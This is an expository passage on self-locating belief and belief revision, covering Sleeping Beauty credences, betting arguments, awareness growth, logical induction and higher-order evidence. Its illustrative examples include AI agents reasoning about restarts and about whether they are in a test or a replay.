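Three equally probable points remain and the coin landed heads at one of them, so his credence in heads should be 1/3. (One sentence in Halpern's paper gives 2/3, but the points it lists give 1/3.) His credence that clock B is right should also be 1/3.

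When the true time is 11:30, his credence in heads will depend on which clock is right. If clock A is right, he will see the readings above and his credence will be 1/3. If clock B is right, the clocks will read 10:30 and 11:30, the light will be on whichever way the coin landed, and his credence will be 1/2. At the start of the evening his credence is 1/2, even though he knows that at 11:30 it will be either 1/3 or 1/2, with an average of 5/12. Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle has a worse problem. On the supposition that at 11:30 he will have a credence of 1/3 that clock B is right, the principle requires him to have that credence now. But he will have that credence at 11:30 only if clock A is right, so on that supposition clock B is certainly wrong.

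Halpern replies that the prisoner never knows when it is 11:30, so he can't identify the belief he is supposed to trust. He can, however, tell when clock B reads 12:30. The light will then be on with probability 3/4, which lowers his credence in heads to 1/3, or off with probability 1/4, which makes him certain of heads. His expected credence is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as his original credence. An agent that reads timestamps from two servers an hour apart can keep its expectations consistent in the same way, by planning around the timestamps it will read rather than the actual time.

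### Arguments for one third

Elga's own argument for 1/3 starts with what Beauty should believe if the researchers wake her and tell her it is Monday, not with a count of wakings. Since they wake her on Monday either way, they could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. She would then be thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. So before they told her the day, she should have considered "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" equally likely. If the coin landed tails, she has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, which makes "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" equally likely too. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and her credence in heads should be 1/3.

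Halpern objects that Elga treats being told that it is Monday as equivalent to its being Monday. The jailer's prisoner made a similar mistake when he conditioned on the content of a message and ignored how it reached him. Halpern adds runs to the model in which someone tells Beauty the day. The dividing method gives heads 1/2 in those runs, as Elga wants, but it also gives 1/2 when nobody has told her anything. Elga's first step therefore doesn't force the answer 1/3, though 1/3 could still be right.

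The counting method is an instance of a more general rule called the self-indication assumption. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) defines it as reasoning as if one were randomly selected from all the observers who, for all one knows, might exist. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, one keeps the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and, within each world, reasons as if randomly selected from the observers who exist there. The answers can depend on the reference class, which is the set of observers one chooses to include. The self-indication assumption avoids that problem, but it favours hypotheses with more observers, as in the example with 9,900 wakings, and it breaks down if the expected number of observers is infinite.

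Titelbaum argues for 1/3 without counting observers. He says conditioning fails when an agent loses a certainty, as Beauty loses "today is Sunday". He therefore permits conditioning between two times only if the agent is still certain at the second of everything she was certain of at the first. If words such as "today" prevent this, she replaces them with descriptions whose meaning doesn't shift. His example is Olga, who wakes to a clock blinking 6 a.m., which she knows is wrong by a few hours at most. She goes back to sleep and wakes again to find it blinking 2 p.m. She can't condition on "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", because earlier she was certain that this was false. But when she first woke, she already had a credence that her second waking would be in the afternoon, given that the clock would then read 2 p.m. That should now be her credence that it is afternoon.

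Beauty has no such description of "today", which might be her first waking or her second, so Titelbaum gives her one. A friend on the research team rolls a die. If the result is odd, the friend leaves a red paper by her bed on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, and if it is even, the other way round. Suppose she wakes and sees red. "Today" is now "the day of the red paper", and what she has learned is that she is awake on that day. If the coin landed tails, this was certain to happen. If it landed heads, it had a probability of 1/2, because the red paper had to fall on Monday. Ordinary conditioning then gives

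(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

Seeing blue would give the same result. Titelbaum concludes that Beauty's credence should be 1/3 even without the papers, because the die has nothing to do with the coin.

This example is a problem for the dividing method, which also gives 1/3 once the coloured papers are added. Whichever colour Beauty saw, she would lower her probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the colour is irrelevant to the coin. Halpern's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a Beauty who wakes on Tuesday has forgotten Monday's colour.

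*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes how halfers can stay at 1/2 by treating Beauty's present waking as a random draw from all her wakings in that run. The draw is then as likely to be red on tails as on heads, so seeing red is not evidence about the coin. The disagreement is now about the protocol, as it was with the jailer. Titelbaum's calculation seems better supported here, because the researchers toss a coin and the friend rolls a die, but nobody draws a waking at random.

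### Arguments for one half

David Lewis's argument for 1/2 has three premises. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. The only evidence she gains on waking is that today is Monday or Tuesday. Only new and relevant evidence should change a credence, and this evidence is irrelevant to the coin. Titelbaum points out that Lewis never explains why the evidence is irrelevant.

On Lewis's position, Beauty wakes with a credence of 1/2 in "heads and Monday" and 1/4 in "tails and Monday". If the researchers then tell her it is Monday, conditioning raises her credence in heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even if they haven't tossed the coin yet. Lewis accepted this awkward consequence and held that she has evidence about the outcome that entitles her to depart from the known chance. Nick Bostrom avoids the consequence by keeping her credence in heads at 1/2 before and after she hears the day. He argues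 that she learns both that it is Monday and that someone has told her so, and that she shouldn't condition on the first alone. Titelbaum replies that if Beauty knows the researchers will tell her the day at every waking, the fact that she was told adds only that some time has passed.

| Credence in heads | On waking | Told it is Monday | Told it is Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
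| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bostrom | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If Beauty knows that the researchers will tell her the day, her credence in heads on waking should equal the average of her possible credences after hearing it, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is. Her credence in heads would be 0 if she heard it was Tuesday, so the average is her credence that it is Monday multiplied by her credence in heads if she hears it is Monday. Elga's answer meets this condition, because 2/3 × 1/2 is 1/3, and so does Lewis's, because 3/4 × 2/3 is 1/2. On Bostrom's answer, her waking credence is 1/2 but the average is lower unless she is certain that it isn't Tuesday, so she can foresee that hearing the day will, on average, lower her credence in heads. Caie, in *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*, starts from the principle that people who have pooled everything they know should be able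 to agree about the coin, and shows that the standard halfer and thirder answers both conflict with it.

Darren Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, offers a reason for Lewis's third premise. Suppose you are on a rollercoaster and can see the top of the loop ahead. When you get there, you come to believe "I am at the top", but you knew all along that you would. Time has passed and you have discovered nothing, so your beliefs about the rest of the world should stay the same. If you had been unsure where you were and then found out, you would have made a discovery that you should condition on, and your other beliefs might change. Beauty's waking is like reaching the top of the loop, because she knew it was coming, but she makes a discovery when she is told what day it is. Bradley says that the prisoner with two clocks also makes a discovery,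 and that it isn't only about the time.

The comparison with the rollercoaster is imperfect because a passenger at the top of the loop knows exactly where she is, whereas Beauty knew on Sunday what day it was and no longer does. Bradley acknowledges that agents in the problem cases learn only imprecisely where they are.

In *Belief update*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a rule for revising credences as time passes. An agent first moves its credence in each centred world to that world's successor, the next point at which the agent receives information, and then conditions on the new evidence. Beauty's Sunday credence that it is Sunday can become a Monday credence that it is Monday, so no credence has to rise from zero.

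Schwarz contrasts this with rules that use the agent's later sense of time to decide how far to move its old credences. Suppose you are about to go into a coma. You are 90% sure that the doctors will wake you after a week and 10% sure that they will wake you after a day, and you know that either way you will wake up feeling that only a day or two has passed. You should ignore the feeling and remain 90% sure that it has been a week. But if you would give 90% to one day and 1% to a week based on the feeling alone, and you use those figures to move your old credences, one day gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a week gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. You then wake up about 91% sure that it has been a day.

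If Beauty's coin lands tails, her beliefs on Monday and Tuesday both develop directly from those she had on Sunday, because the researchers erase her memory of Monday. Schwarz treats this as one agent splitting into two, and reports that every account of splitting he knows of leaves her probability for heads at 1/2. He thinks 1/2 is the most plausible answer if rationality includes rules about how beliefs should change over time, but the answer is 1/3 if an agent should simply believe whatever its present evidence supports.

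In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz claims that under the usual idealised conditions, following the shifting rule uniquely maximises expected accuracy and is the only protection against a sure loss from bets made over time. He adds that he doesn't think this has convinced anyone. Part of the difficulty may be that the rule lets an agent keep beliefs that its evidence no longer supports. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, he defends keeping such beliefs when an agent's evidence about its own position gets worse, arguing that dropping them would foreseeably make the agent less accurate.

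### Whether any answer is correct

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that rationality does not constrain pure self-locating beliefs, except perhaps by requiring them to obey the laws of probability. A self-locating belief is pure if all the observers you might be are in the same possible world and have the same experiences. For example, if someone makes a perfect duplicate of you while you sleep, both of you can know every physical fact and still not know which one you are. No physical process placed you in one body and not the other, so there is no process for your credence to match. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is does not have a pure self-locating belief, because they lack an ordinary fact about when their body woke up.

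Repeated trials couldn't test such a credence either. We could follow one observer through many trials only if something distinguished that observer from the others, and then the uncertainty would no longer be pure. Bets don't settle it. Adlam imagines five copies of a person. An experimenter randomly assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then feeds each copy in proportion to its number. Each copy bets on its own number before it can notice its weight. If the copies want to maximize the group's winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should all bet on 10. On Adlam's view, the "credence" here only reflects how much the agent cares about each copy.

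The same thing happens if we score Beauty's credences for accuracy. Suppose her credence in heads is p and we use squared error. If we add up the errors at all her wakings, the expected total is

½(1 − p)² + ½ × 2p²,

which is smallest when p is 1/3. If we take the average error per experiment, the 2 disappears and the best value is 1/2.

Beauty's uncertainty is only partly self-locating, because the coin toss is an ordinary event and only her uncertainty about whether it is Monday or Tuesday, given tails, is purely self-locating. Adlam therefore suggests that Bostrom's pair of answers is right. This also offers a way to avoid the problem with averages, because if nothing constrains her credence that it is Tuesday, she has no particular expected future credence to match. Halpern and Tuttle similarly assigned no probabilities to the two days. The drawback is that Beauty has no rational guidance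 on what day it is, even if she has to catch a train on Tuesday.

### Bets against both answers

Christopher Hitchcock devised a set of bets that guarantees a loss for halfers, and Halpern devised a similar set against thirders. In the table, the bookmaker knows no more than Beauty does, and Beauty considers each ticket fair when she buys it.

| Ticket | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
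| **Against a halfer** | | |
| Sunday: costs $15, pays $30 on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Every waking: costs $10, pays $20 on heads | +$10 | −$10 twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |
| **Against a thirder** | | |
| Sunday: costs $15, pays $30 on heads | +$15 | −$15 |
| Every waking: costs $20, pays $30 on tails, settled once per experiment | −$20 | +$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The halfer loses because her second ticket counts twice on tails, and the thirder loses because hers counts only once, however often she accepts it. Halfers and thirders disagree about whether to count wakings or experiments, and each set of bets already uses one of those two ways of counting.

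Halfers can also avoid a sure loss from Hitchcock's bets by using evidential rather than causal decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. An evidential halfer reasons that if she buys the $10 ticket now, she also buys it at any other waking. She would then gain $10 on heads and lose $20 on tails, so she declines. Rachael Briggs proved that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both safe from sure losses, provided that Beauty has the same information at every waking.

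Conitzer shows that this proviso matters. In his version, the researchers wake Beauty on both days. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and a second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if the second coin gives grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket that pays $33 if the second coin gives "opposite". In a white room, halfers and thirders should both have a credence of 2/3 in "opposite". A causal thinker expects this ticket to pay $22 and declines it. An evidential thinker assumes that she would make the same choice in a black room, so she expects to gain $18 with probability 2/3 and lose $24 with probability 1/3. She accepts because this is worth $4 on average. If the second coin gives grey, she gains $22 on the first ticket and loses $24 on the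 other. If it gives "opposite", she loses $20 on the first ticket and gains $9 on each of the other two. She loses $2 overall in both cases.

This favours the causal thirder. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reports more generally that when the payoffs from separate decisions simply add up, a causal thirder always maximises her expected total, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. It also discusses a more complex game devised by Shaw, who argues that halfers decide correctly in it and thirders do not. So success at betting supports 1/3 for a large and common class of decisions, but not for all.

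### Choosing a policy in advance

Armstrong concludes that a credence is the wrong thing to look for. Beauty can decide on Sunday, when nobody disputes the probabilities, how she will act whenever she wakes. Suppose that at each waking someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she has to settle the highest price she will pay. Call the price x. If all the money goes to one cause, each tails waking adds to the total, and the expected gain is

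½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x.

She should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares instead about the average gain of her waking selves, the expected gain is

½(1 − x) + ½(−x) = ½ − x,

and she should buy only below £1/2, as a halfer would. The difference comes entirely from what she values.

Later selves will keep to a policy only if they share the earlier self's goals and can remember the policy or work it out again. Some agents, such as copies that a machine has just created, have no Sunday self. Armstrong recommends that they do what a common ancestor would have chosen for them, because he holds that the history of a decision problem shouldn't matter if the choices and results are the same. He proposes that two agents who aren't identical look for an assumption about how their decisions are linked that comes true if both adopt it. He leaves open how such agents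 should divide the gains.

Armstrong's method is the most useful of these proposals for an agent that has to act, because it uses only the coin's probability and the agent's goals. It doesn't help someone who asks Beauty how likely heads is. She can reply that the coin lands heads in half of all experiments and that a third of all wakings follow heads, and ask which figure the person wants.

### An instance that may be a restart

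Suppose an operator runs an AI agent from a saved state to place one order with a supplier. In 90% of jobs, the agent starts once. In the other 10%, a fault occurs after the agent has placed the order, and a supervising program restarts it nine times from the same state, with no memory of the earlier starts. If every start looks the same, the dividing method gives a credence of 0.1 that the job is faulty. The counting method gives about 0.53, because ten typical jobs contain 19 starts, and 10 of those are in the faulty job.

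Suppose a duplicate order costs $5 and looking up whether an order already exists costs $1. An agent that never checks loses an average of 0.1 × 9 × $5 = $4.50 per job, while one that always checks spends 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × 10 × $1 = $1.90. Checking is therefore better, and the operator can work this out without deciding what the agent should believe. An agent that used 0.1 and considered only its present start would expect a duplicate to cost it 0.1 × 0.9 × $5 = $0.45, and would wrongly skip the $1 check. If it used 0.53, it would expect a cost of about $2.37 and would check. The counting method succeeds here because the costs add up across starts. If gains and losses counted only once per job, regardless of the number of starts, 0.1 would lead to the right decision.

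In practice, starts rarely look exactly alike. If each one receives a random session number, the number works like Titelbaum's coloured paper. Any given number is about ten times as likely to appear in a job with ten starts as in a job with one. An agent that conditions on its number having appeared will therefore raise its probability of ten starts from 0.1 to about 0.53, whatever the number is.

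The operator can remove most of the uncertainty by storing a count of the starts outside the agent's saved state. If the count is 1, the fault hasn't happened yet, and the natural credence that it will happen is the operator's 10%. Elga's reasoning gives this figure, but Lewis's gives about 1%, because on his view the agent is ten times more likely to find itself on the first start in a job with one start than in a job with ten.

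## A coin that fits none of the hypotheses: possibilities never considered

Sleeping Beauty knew every waking the experiment could contain and was only unsure which one she was in. An agent is worse off if the truth is something it has never considered. A coin from the discussion of Demski's *Radical Probabilism* shows how conditioning behaves in that case. The coin lands heads once, then tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last.

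An agent watching a coin assumes that the coin has one fixed chance of landing heads, and starts with its credence spread evenly over every possible value of that chance. Under this assumption, only the total numbers of heads and tails affect its credence about the next flip. After h heads in n flips, conditioning gives a credence of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip will be heads.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Credence in heads on the next flip | Credence that the coin favours heads |
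|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 31 | 26 | 0.82 | 0.9999 |
| 156 | 26 | 0.17 | below 10^-17 |
| 781 | 651 | 0.83 | above 1 − 10^-80 |

Each run of tails is five times as long as the run of heads before it, so after every run of tails exactly one flip in six has been heads. After a long run of heads, close to five in six have been. The agent's estimate swings between these two fractions forever, and each time the agent becomes more certain of the direction of the bias. After 781 flips, it expects heads for the next 521 flips, all of which are tails. Someone who guessed that each flip would match the last would make only five mistakes in the first 3,906 flips.

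The agent has applied Bayes' theorem correctly, but it wrongly assumed that the truth is among its hypotheses, an assumption often called realizability. Under all its hypotheses, the flips are independent, so no sequence of results can make it suspect that they aren't. A list of false hypotheses can still be useful if one of them predicts best in the long run, because credence will then concentrate on that one. But with this coin, the best hypothesis alternates between a bias near 5/6 and a bias near 1/6.

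Demski's dogmatist replies that the lengthening runs should have been on the list of hypotheses. But someone could then design another coin that fits nothing on the longer list. In some situations no list could be complete. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each work out what the other expects and then do something else, neither can have a correct model of the other. At best, they can treat each other's moves as random.

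### Leaving room for "none of these"

One response is to reserve some credence for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony was an early advocate, in 1970. Suppose an agent starting a new job has credence 0.6 that it is in a test and 0.4 that it is live. With a catch-all, it might lower these to 0.54 and 0.36 and reserve 0.10. If it later realises that it could be processing a replay of a recorded session, it can move 0.06 from the catch-all to the replay and keep its other credences the same. But if a credence of 0.2 in the replay seems right, the catch-all is too small to supply it.

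A harder problem is deciding what the catch-all predicts, since the agent can't update its credence in it without likelihoods. Suppose the agent watching the coin starts with a credence of 0.1 in the catch-all and takes it to predict that each flip is equally likely to be heads or tails. After 31 flips, the evidence favours the fixed biases over the catch-all by about 395 to 1, because most of the flips were heads, as a biased coin would explain. The agent's credence in the catch-all falls to 0.0003, although the catch-all is true. By flip 1,302, when heads and tails are level, the evidence favours the catch-all by about 29 to 1 and the agent's credence in it is 0.76. That credence then falls again, so it swings like the estimates the catch-all was supposed to correct.

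Demski suggests a "Socratic" hypothesis, which stands for "I don't know" and doesn't have to give probabilities that sum to 1. It could give 0.6 to both heads and tails, for instance. This makes the agent quicker to suspect that its list of hypotheses is incomplete, and higher numbers make it quicker still. But it can also make the agent abandon a correct hypothesis. If the coin is fair, the odds favoring the Socratic hypothesis over the fair-coin hypothesis grow by a factor of 1.2 with every flip, or about 9,100 after fifty flips.

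The agent could also test its assumptions directly. If the 31 flips were independent, all orders of 26 heads and 5 tails would be equally likely, and the five tails would come in a single block in only 27 of 169,911 orders, or about 1 in 6,300. An agent that ran this test would know by flip 31 that something was wrong, but not what. It would have to think of the right test, though, and with enough data some test will reject almost any model, including useful ones.

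Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can understand a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that "none of these" makes sense only against a complete set of possibilities, which by assumption the agent can't describe. They concede that people have credences in many things they can't spell out, and they don't object to an agent using a catch-all, but they deny that rationality requires one. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and argues that orthodox Bayesianism handles new possibilities well, because each one splits a possibility already in the agent's set. Even if de Canson is right, the agent still needs likelihoods for the catch-all.

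Researchers have made more progress on how large the reserve should be. Steele and Stefánsson describe a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in which the reserve's size depends on how often the agent has missed something before. If 3 of its last 20 jobs turned out to be something it hadn't considered, the agent might reserve a probability of 0.15. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and whose choices show how likely they think such discoveries are.

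### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose the agent had no catch-all, only credence 0.6 in "test" and 0.4 in "live", and then thought of a third possibility, a replay. It couldn't use conditioning to set a credence in a replay, because it had no earlier credence in one to update. Philosophers call this awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility that wasn't among one's earlier hypotheses.

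The best-known proposal comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Their rule keeps the ratios between the old credences when a new possibility appears. If the agent gives the replay 0.2, it multiplies its other credences by the remaining 0.8:

test: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and live: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The ratio is still 3 to 2. If the agent later rules out a replay, conditioning returns its probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule is called reverse Bayesianism.

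The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 credence in the replay. A credence of 0.01 or 0.9 would preserve the ratio equally well, so two agents could follow the rule from the same starting point and reach opposite conclusions about whether they are watching a recording. The rule also assumes that discovering a new possibility doesn't rule out any old ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax that assumption.

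Keeping the ratio seems reasonable for "test" and "live", because a replay excludes both. It is less reasonable for broader descriptions that a replay could satisfy. Suppose commands have real effects only if the system is live. At first the agent has credence 0.4 that its commands have real effects and 0.6 that they don't. Once the agent assigns 0.2 to a replay, those credences become 0.32 and 0.68. The ratio changes because commands have no real effects in a replay, so all of the replay's 0.2 counts toward the second credence. An agent that kept the ratio at 3 to 2 would contradict its credences in "test" and "live".

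### A singer in the shower

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows how hard it is to say which ratios between credences the agent should keep. In the example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower, and give credence 1/2 to the landlord and 1/2 to Bob. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Until then, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" had the same credence. If their ratio can't change, they must stay equal, which leaves no credence for the possibility that the singer is the other tenant.

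Keeping only the ratios between the most specific possibilities, in this case the landlord and Bob, fixes the problem in the singer example but not in Mahtani's second example. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you gave Stonehenge a credence of 0.2 and kept heads and "lion" equal, they would get 0.4 each, so your credence in tails would be 0.6. But learning that tails can show a different picture is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

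| | Original credences | Reasonable credences afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 1/2, Bob 1/2 | Landlord 1/3, Bob 1/3, other tenant 1/3 |
| Coin | Heads 1/2, lion 1/2 | Heads 1/2, lion 1/4, Stonehenge 1/4 |

The exact figures could be different, but in the first case the landlord loses credence to the newcomer, and in the second heads loses none. The original credences have the same structure, so no rule based only on them can give the right answer in both cases. The cases differ in what you know about how each outcome comes about. The coin's shape makes tails as likely as heads whatever is engraved on it, whereas an extra tenant is another person who might be singing.

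Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. Suppose the singer turns out to be another tenant. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised, while an old friend who knew the flat well would be astonished. The two must already have differed in some way, though neither had thought about another tenant. If they differed in their credences, ordinary conditioning might explain how they respond to new evidence. That explanation is plausible for tenants and coins, but Mahtani doesn't extend it to radically new concepts.

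In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds by dividing the change into two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, then extends its credences to the new set. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can judge rules such as reverse Bayesianism, which belong to the second.

### Adding a possibility and splitting one

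The replay was an expansion, because the agent's old list was incomplete. In a refinement, the old list was complete, but the agent divides one or more of its items, such as "test" into "test with internet access" and "test without". A refinement might seem to leave the old credences unchanged, since it only draws finer distinctions.

Steele and Stefánsson disagree, and give the example of choosing whether to see a film at a cinema. You know it will be either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You then realise that the difficulty of the language also matters, because your French and German are poor. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so probably chose a film with easy language, which you associate with thrillers. If your credence in easy language is now 0.8, and your credence in a thriller is 0.6 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, your overall credence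 in a thriller should rise from, say, 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that you couldn't have reached this conclusion earlier, even though you knew about the owner all along, because you lacked the idea that connects the owner to the genre. In their example of expansion, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning your surprise party. This new possibility is evidence for your old hypothesis that your partner and best friend are just good friends, over the hypothesis that they are having an affair.

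Steele and Stefánsson conclude that reverse Bayesianism is right only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. A defender could claim that the ratios stay fixed when the new idea arrives and change in a separate step straight afterwards, but they consider this artificial, since nothing happens in between to cause the second change. The agent has to judge for itself whether the new possibility is irrelevant, much as a user of Jeffrey conditioning has to judge whether rigidity holds.

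### Whether any rule is required

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, takes six arguments for Bayesian conditioning and examines what each implies when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but they lead to three different conclusions about new possibilities.

Some of the arguments, including Greaves and Wallace's accuracy argument, compare plans by their expected results. To calculate expected results, an agent needs a credence in each way its awareness might grow. It can't have these credences, because once it considers a particular new possibility, its awareness has already grown. So these arguments don't constrain the agent.

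On other arguments, the agent's present credences must be a weighted average of those it might end up with. Pettigrew imagines someone with credence 1/2 that Jan is on the political left and 1/2 that she is on the right. This person plans to lower their credence in "left" to 5/12 if they think of a distinction within the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if they think of one within the right. The plan is bizarre, but it meets the requirement because the two figures average to 1/2. Any single change would meet it if the agent could have made a suitable change in the opposite direction.

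The remaining arguments use the old credences as the standard for the new ones. They require every old credence to stay the same in a refinement, but require nothing in an expansion. Pettigrew thinks the requirement for refinements is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan, so you give a credence of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: that she is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. Pettigrew thinks you may reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, which raises your credence that she is some kind of liberal to 1/2.

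This seems right only if the thirds came from counting the options. If they came from a survey of Jan's town, learning a finer classification would give you no reason to change them. Likewise, an agent that based its 0.6 for "test" on its past jobs should keep that figure when it learns that there are two kinds of test.

On Pettigrew's account, an agent's old credences constrain its new ones only while it still accepts the old ones. Thinking of a new possibility can make the agent see that it would have started with different credences had it known of that possibility. It can then adopt those starting credences and condition them on all its evidence. Suppose that, after 31 flips, the agent watching the coin thinks of the hypothesis that the runs lengthen, and decides that it would have given this a prior probability of one in a million. The hypothesis predicts the 31 results with certainty,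 while the fixed biases together give that exact sequence a probability of about 1 in 5.4 million. The odds are therefore about 5.4 to 1 in favour of lengthening runs, a credence of 0.84. The agent needs a record of the flips to do this, and its prior must be small enough to allow for all the other patterns it might have noticed.

This freedom allows changes in credence that are certain to produce more total error than a constant credence would have. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow goes from 0.4 to 0.6 without any new evidence. Their squared errors on the two occasions add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains, while a credence of 0.5 both times would have given 0.50. Pettigrew replies that by the second occasion it is too late to choose 0.5 for both, and that keeping 0.4 would do better than changing to 0.6 only if it stays dry.

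The agent still has some reason to give a new possibility a positive credence. If it thinks of the replay but keeps 0.6 for "test" and 0.4 for "live", it will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it is in a test and $40 for one worth $100 if it is live. It breaks even if it is in a test or live and loses $100 if it is watching a replay, so it can lose but never gain. Pettigrew uses a version of this argument, which he traces to Shimony. The argument rules out a credence of zero but doesn't determine what the credence should be.

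Overlooked possibilities also affect agents that make binding plans. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers AI systems that might commit to a strategy and then discover something that would have changed their minds, much as a player might learn of a crucial rule halfway through a board game. The earlier such a system commits, the less time it has had to think of possibilities it overlooked.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

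Logical induction, the theory Demski prefers, does not start from a list of complete hypotheses. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops the theory for uncertainty about mathematics and program outputs. The theory treats a credence as a price. An agent with credence 0.7 in a claim will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more claims each day.

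A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares. It exploits the agent if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited, where "possible" means consistent with what deduction has established so far. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day risks a limited amount until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it, where "efficient" means that the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the theory, calls it a partial solution.

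Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. For any trader, one can find prices at which the trader has no reason to buy or sell. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets such prices for it.

The agent watching the coin would fail the test, because a trader could keep profiting from it forever. After a long run of tails, the agent sells shares in "the coin favours heads" for almost nothing, and after the next run of heads it buys them back for almost $1. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same argument to prove that a logical inductor's credence in any single claim converges.

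A logical inductor also provably learns patterns. Suppose that a program generates the coin's flips, so that deduction can eventually establish each one. It is easy to work out which run a given flip belongs to, so some efficient trader bets on that pattern. If the agent kept underpricing the correct results, this trader would make unlimited money. The agent's credence in the correct result of each flip must therefore approach 1, even if deduction takes far longer to confirm it. Nobody has to include the lengthening runs in a list of hypotheses beforehand. Unlike a Bayesian hypothesis, a trader also doesn't need a model of everything, because it can bet on one pattern and ignore the rest.

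If no efficient method can predict a sequence, the agent learns frequencies instead. For example, if distant digits of pi are hard to predict, it will assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given one is 7. Now suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The agent will become nearly certain that each new output will be 0, 1 or 2, but its credence that this holds for every input will stay below 1 even in the limit.

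All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of learning are poor, that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and that it doesn't decide what to think about. They also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could have absurd credences for the first million days and still meet the standard. An agent that has just thought of the replay and has to act this afternoon can't get a probability from the theory. It would do better to check how many of its past jobs were replays.

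## A pilot short of oxygen: evidence that one's own reasoning is unreliable

Like every method so far, counting past replays works only if the agent reasons correctly. Philosophers usually study doubts about one's own reasoning with the story of a pilot, whom Topey calls Aisha in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location*. While flying at 10 a.m. on Monday, Aisha works out from evidence gathered since Sunday evening that she has enough fuel to reach an airstrip well beyond her planned destination. She then learns that she is suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing. Hypoxic pilots get calculations like hers right only half the time, and Aisha can't tell that hers is correct.

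The news about the pilot's oxygen is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* discusses the pilot alongside a similar case by the philosopher David Christensen. A student solves a logic puzzle, and a classmate then says that the student's coffee contained a drug that leaves people with a 50% chance of solving such puzzles.

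### Why conditioning ignores the warning

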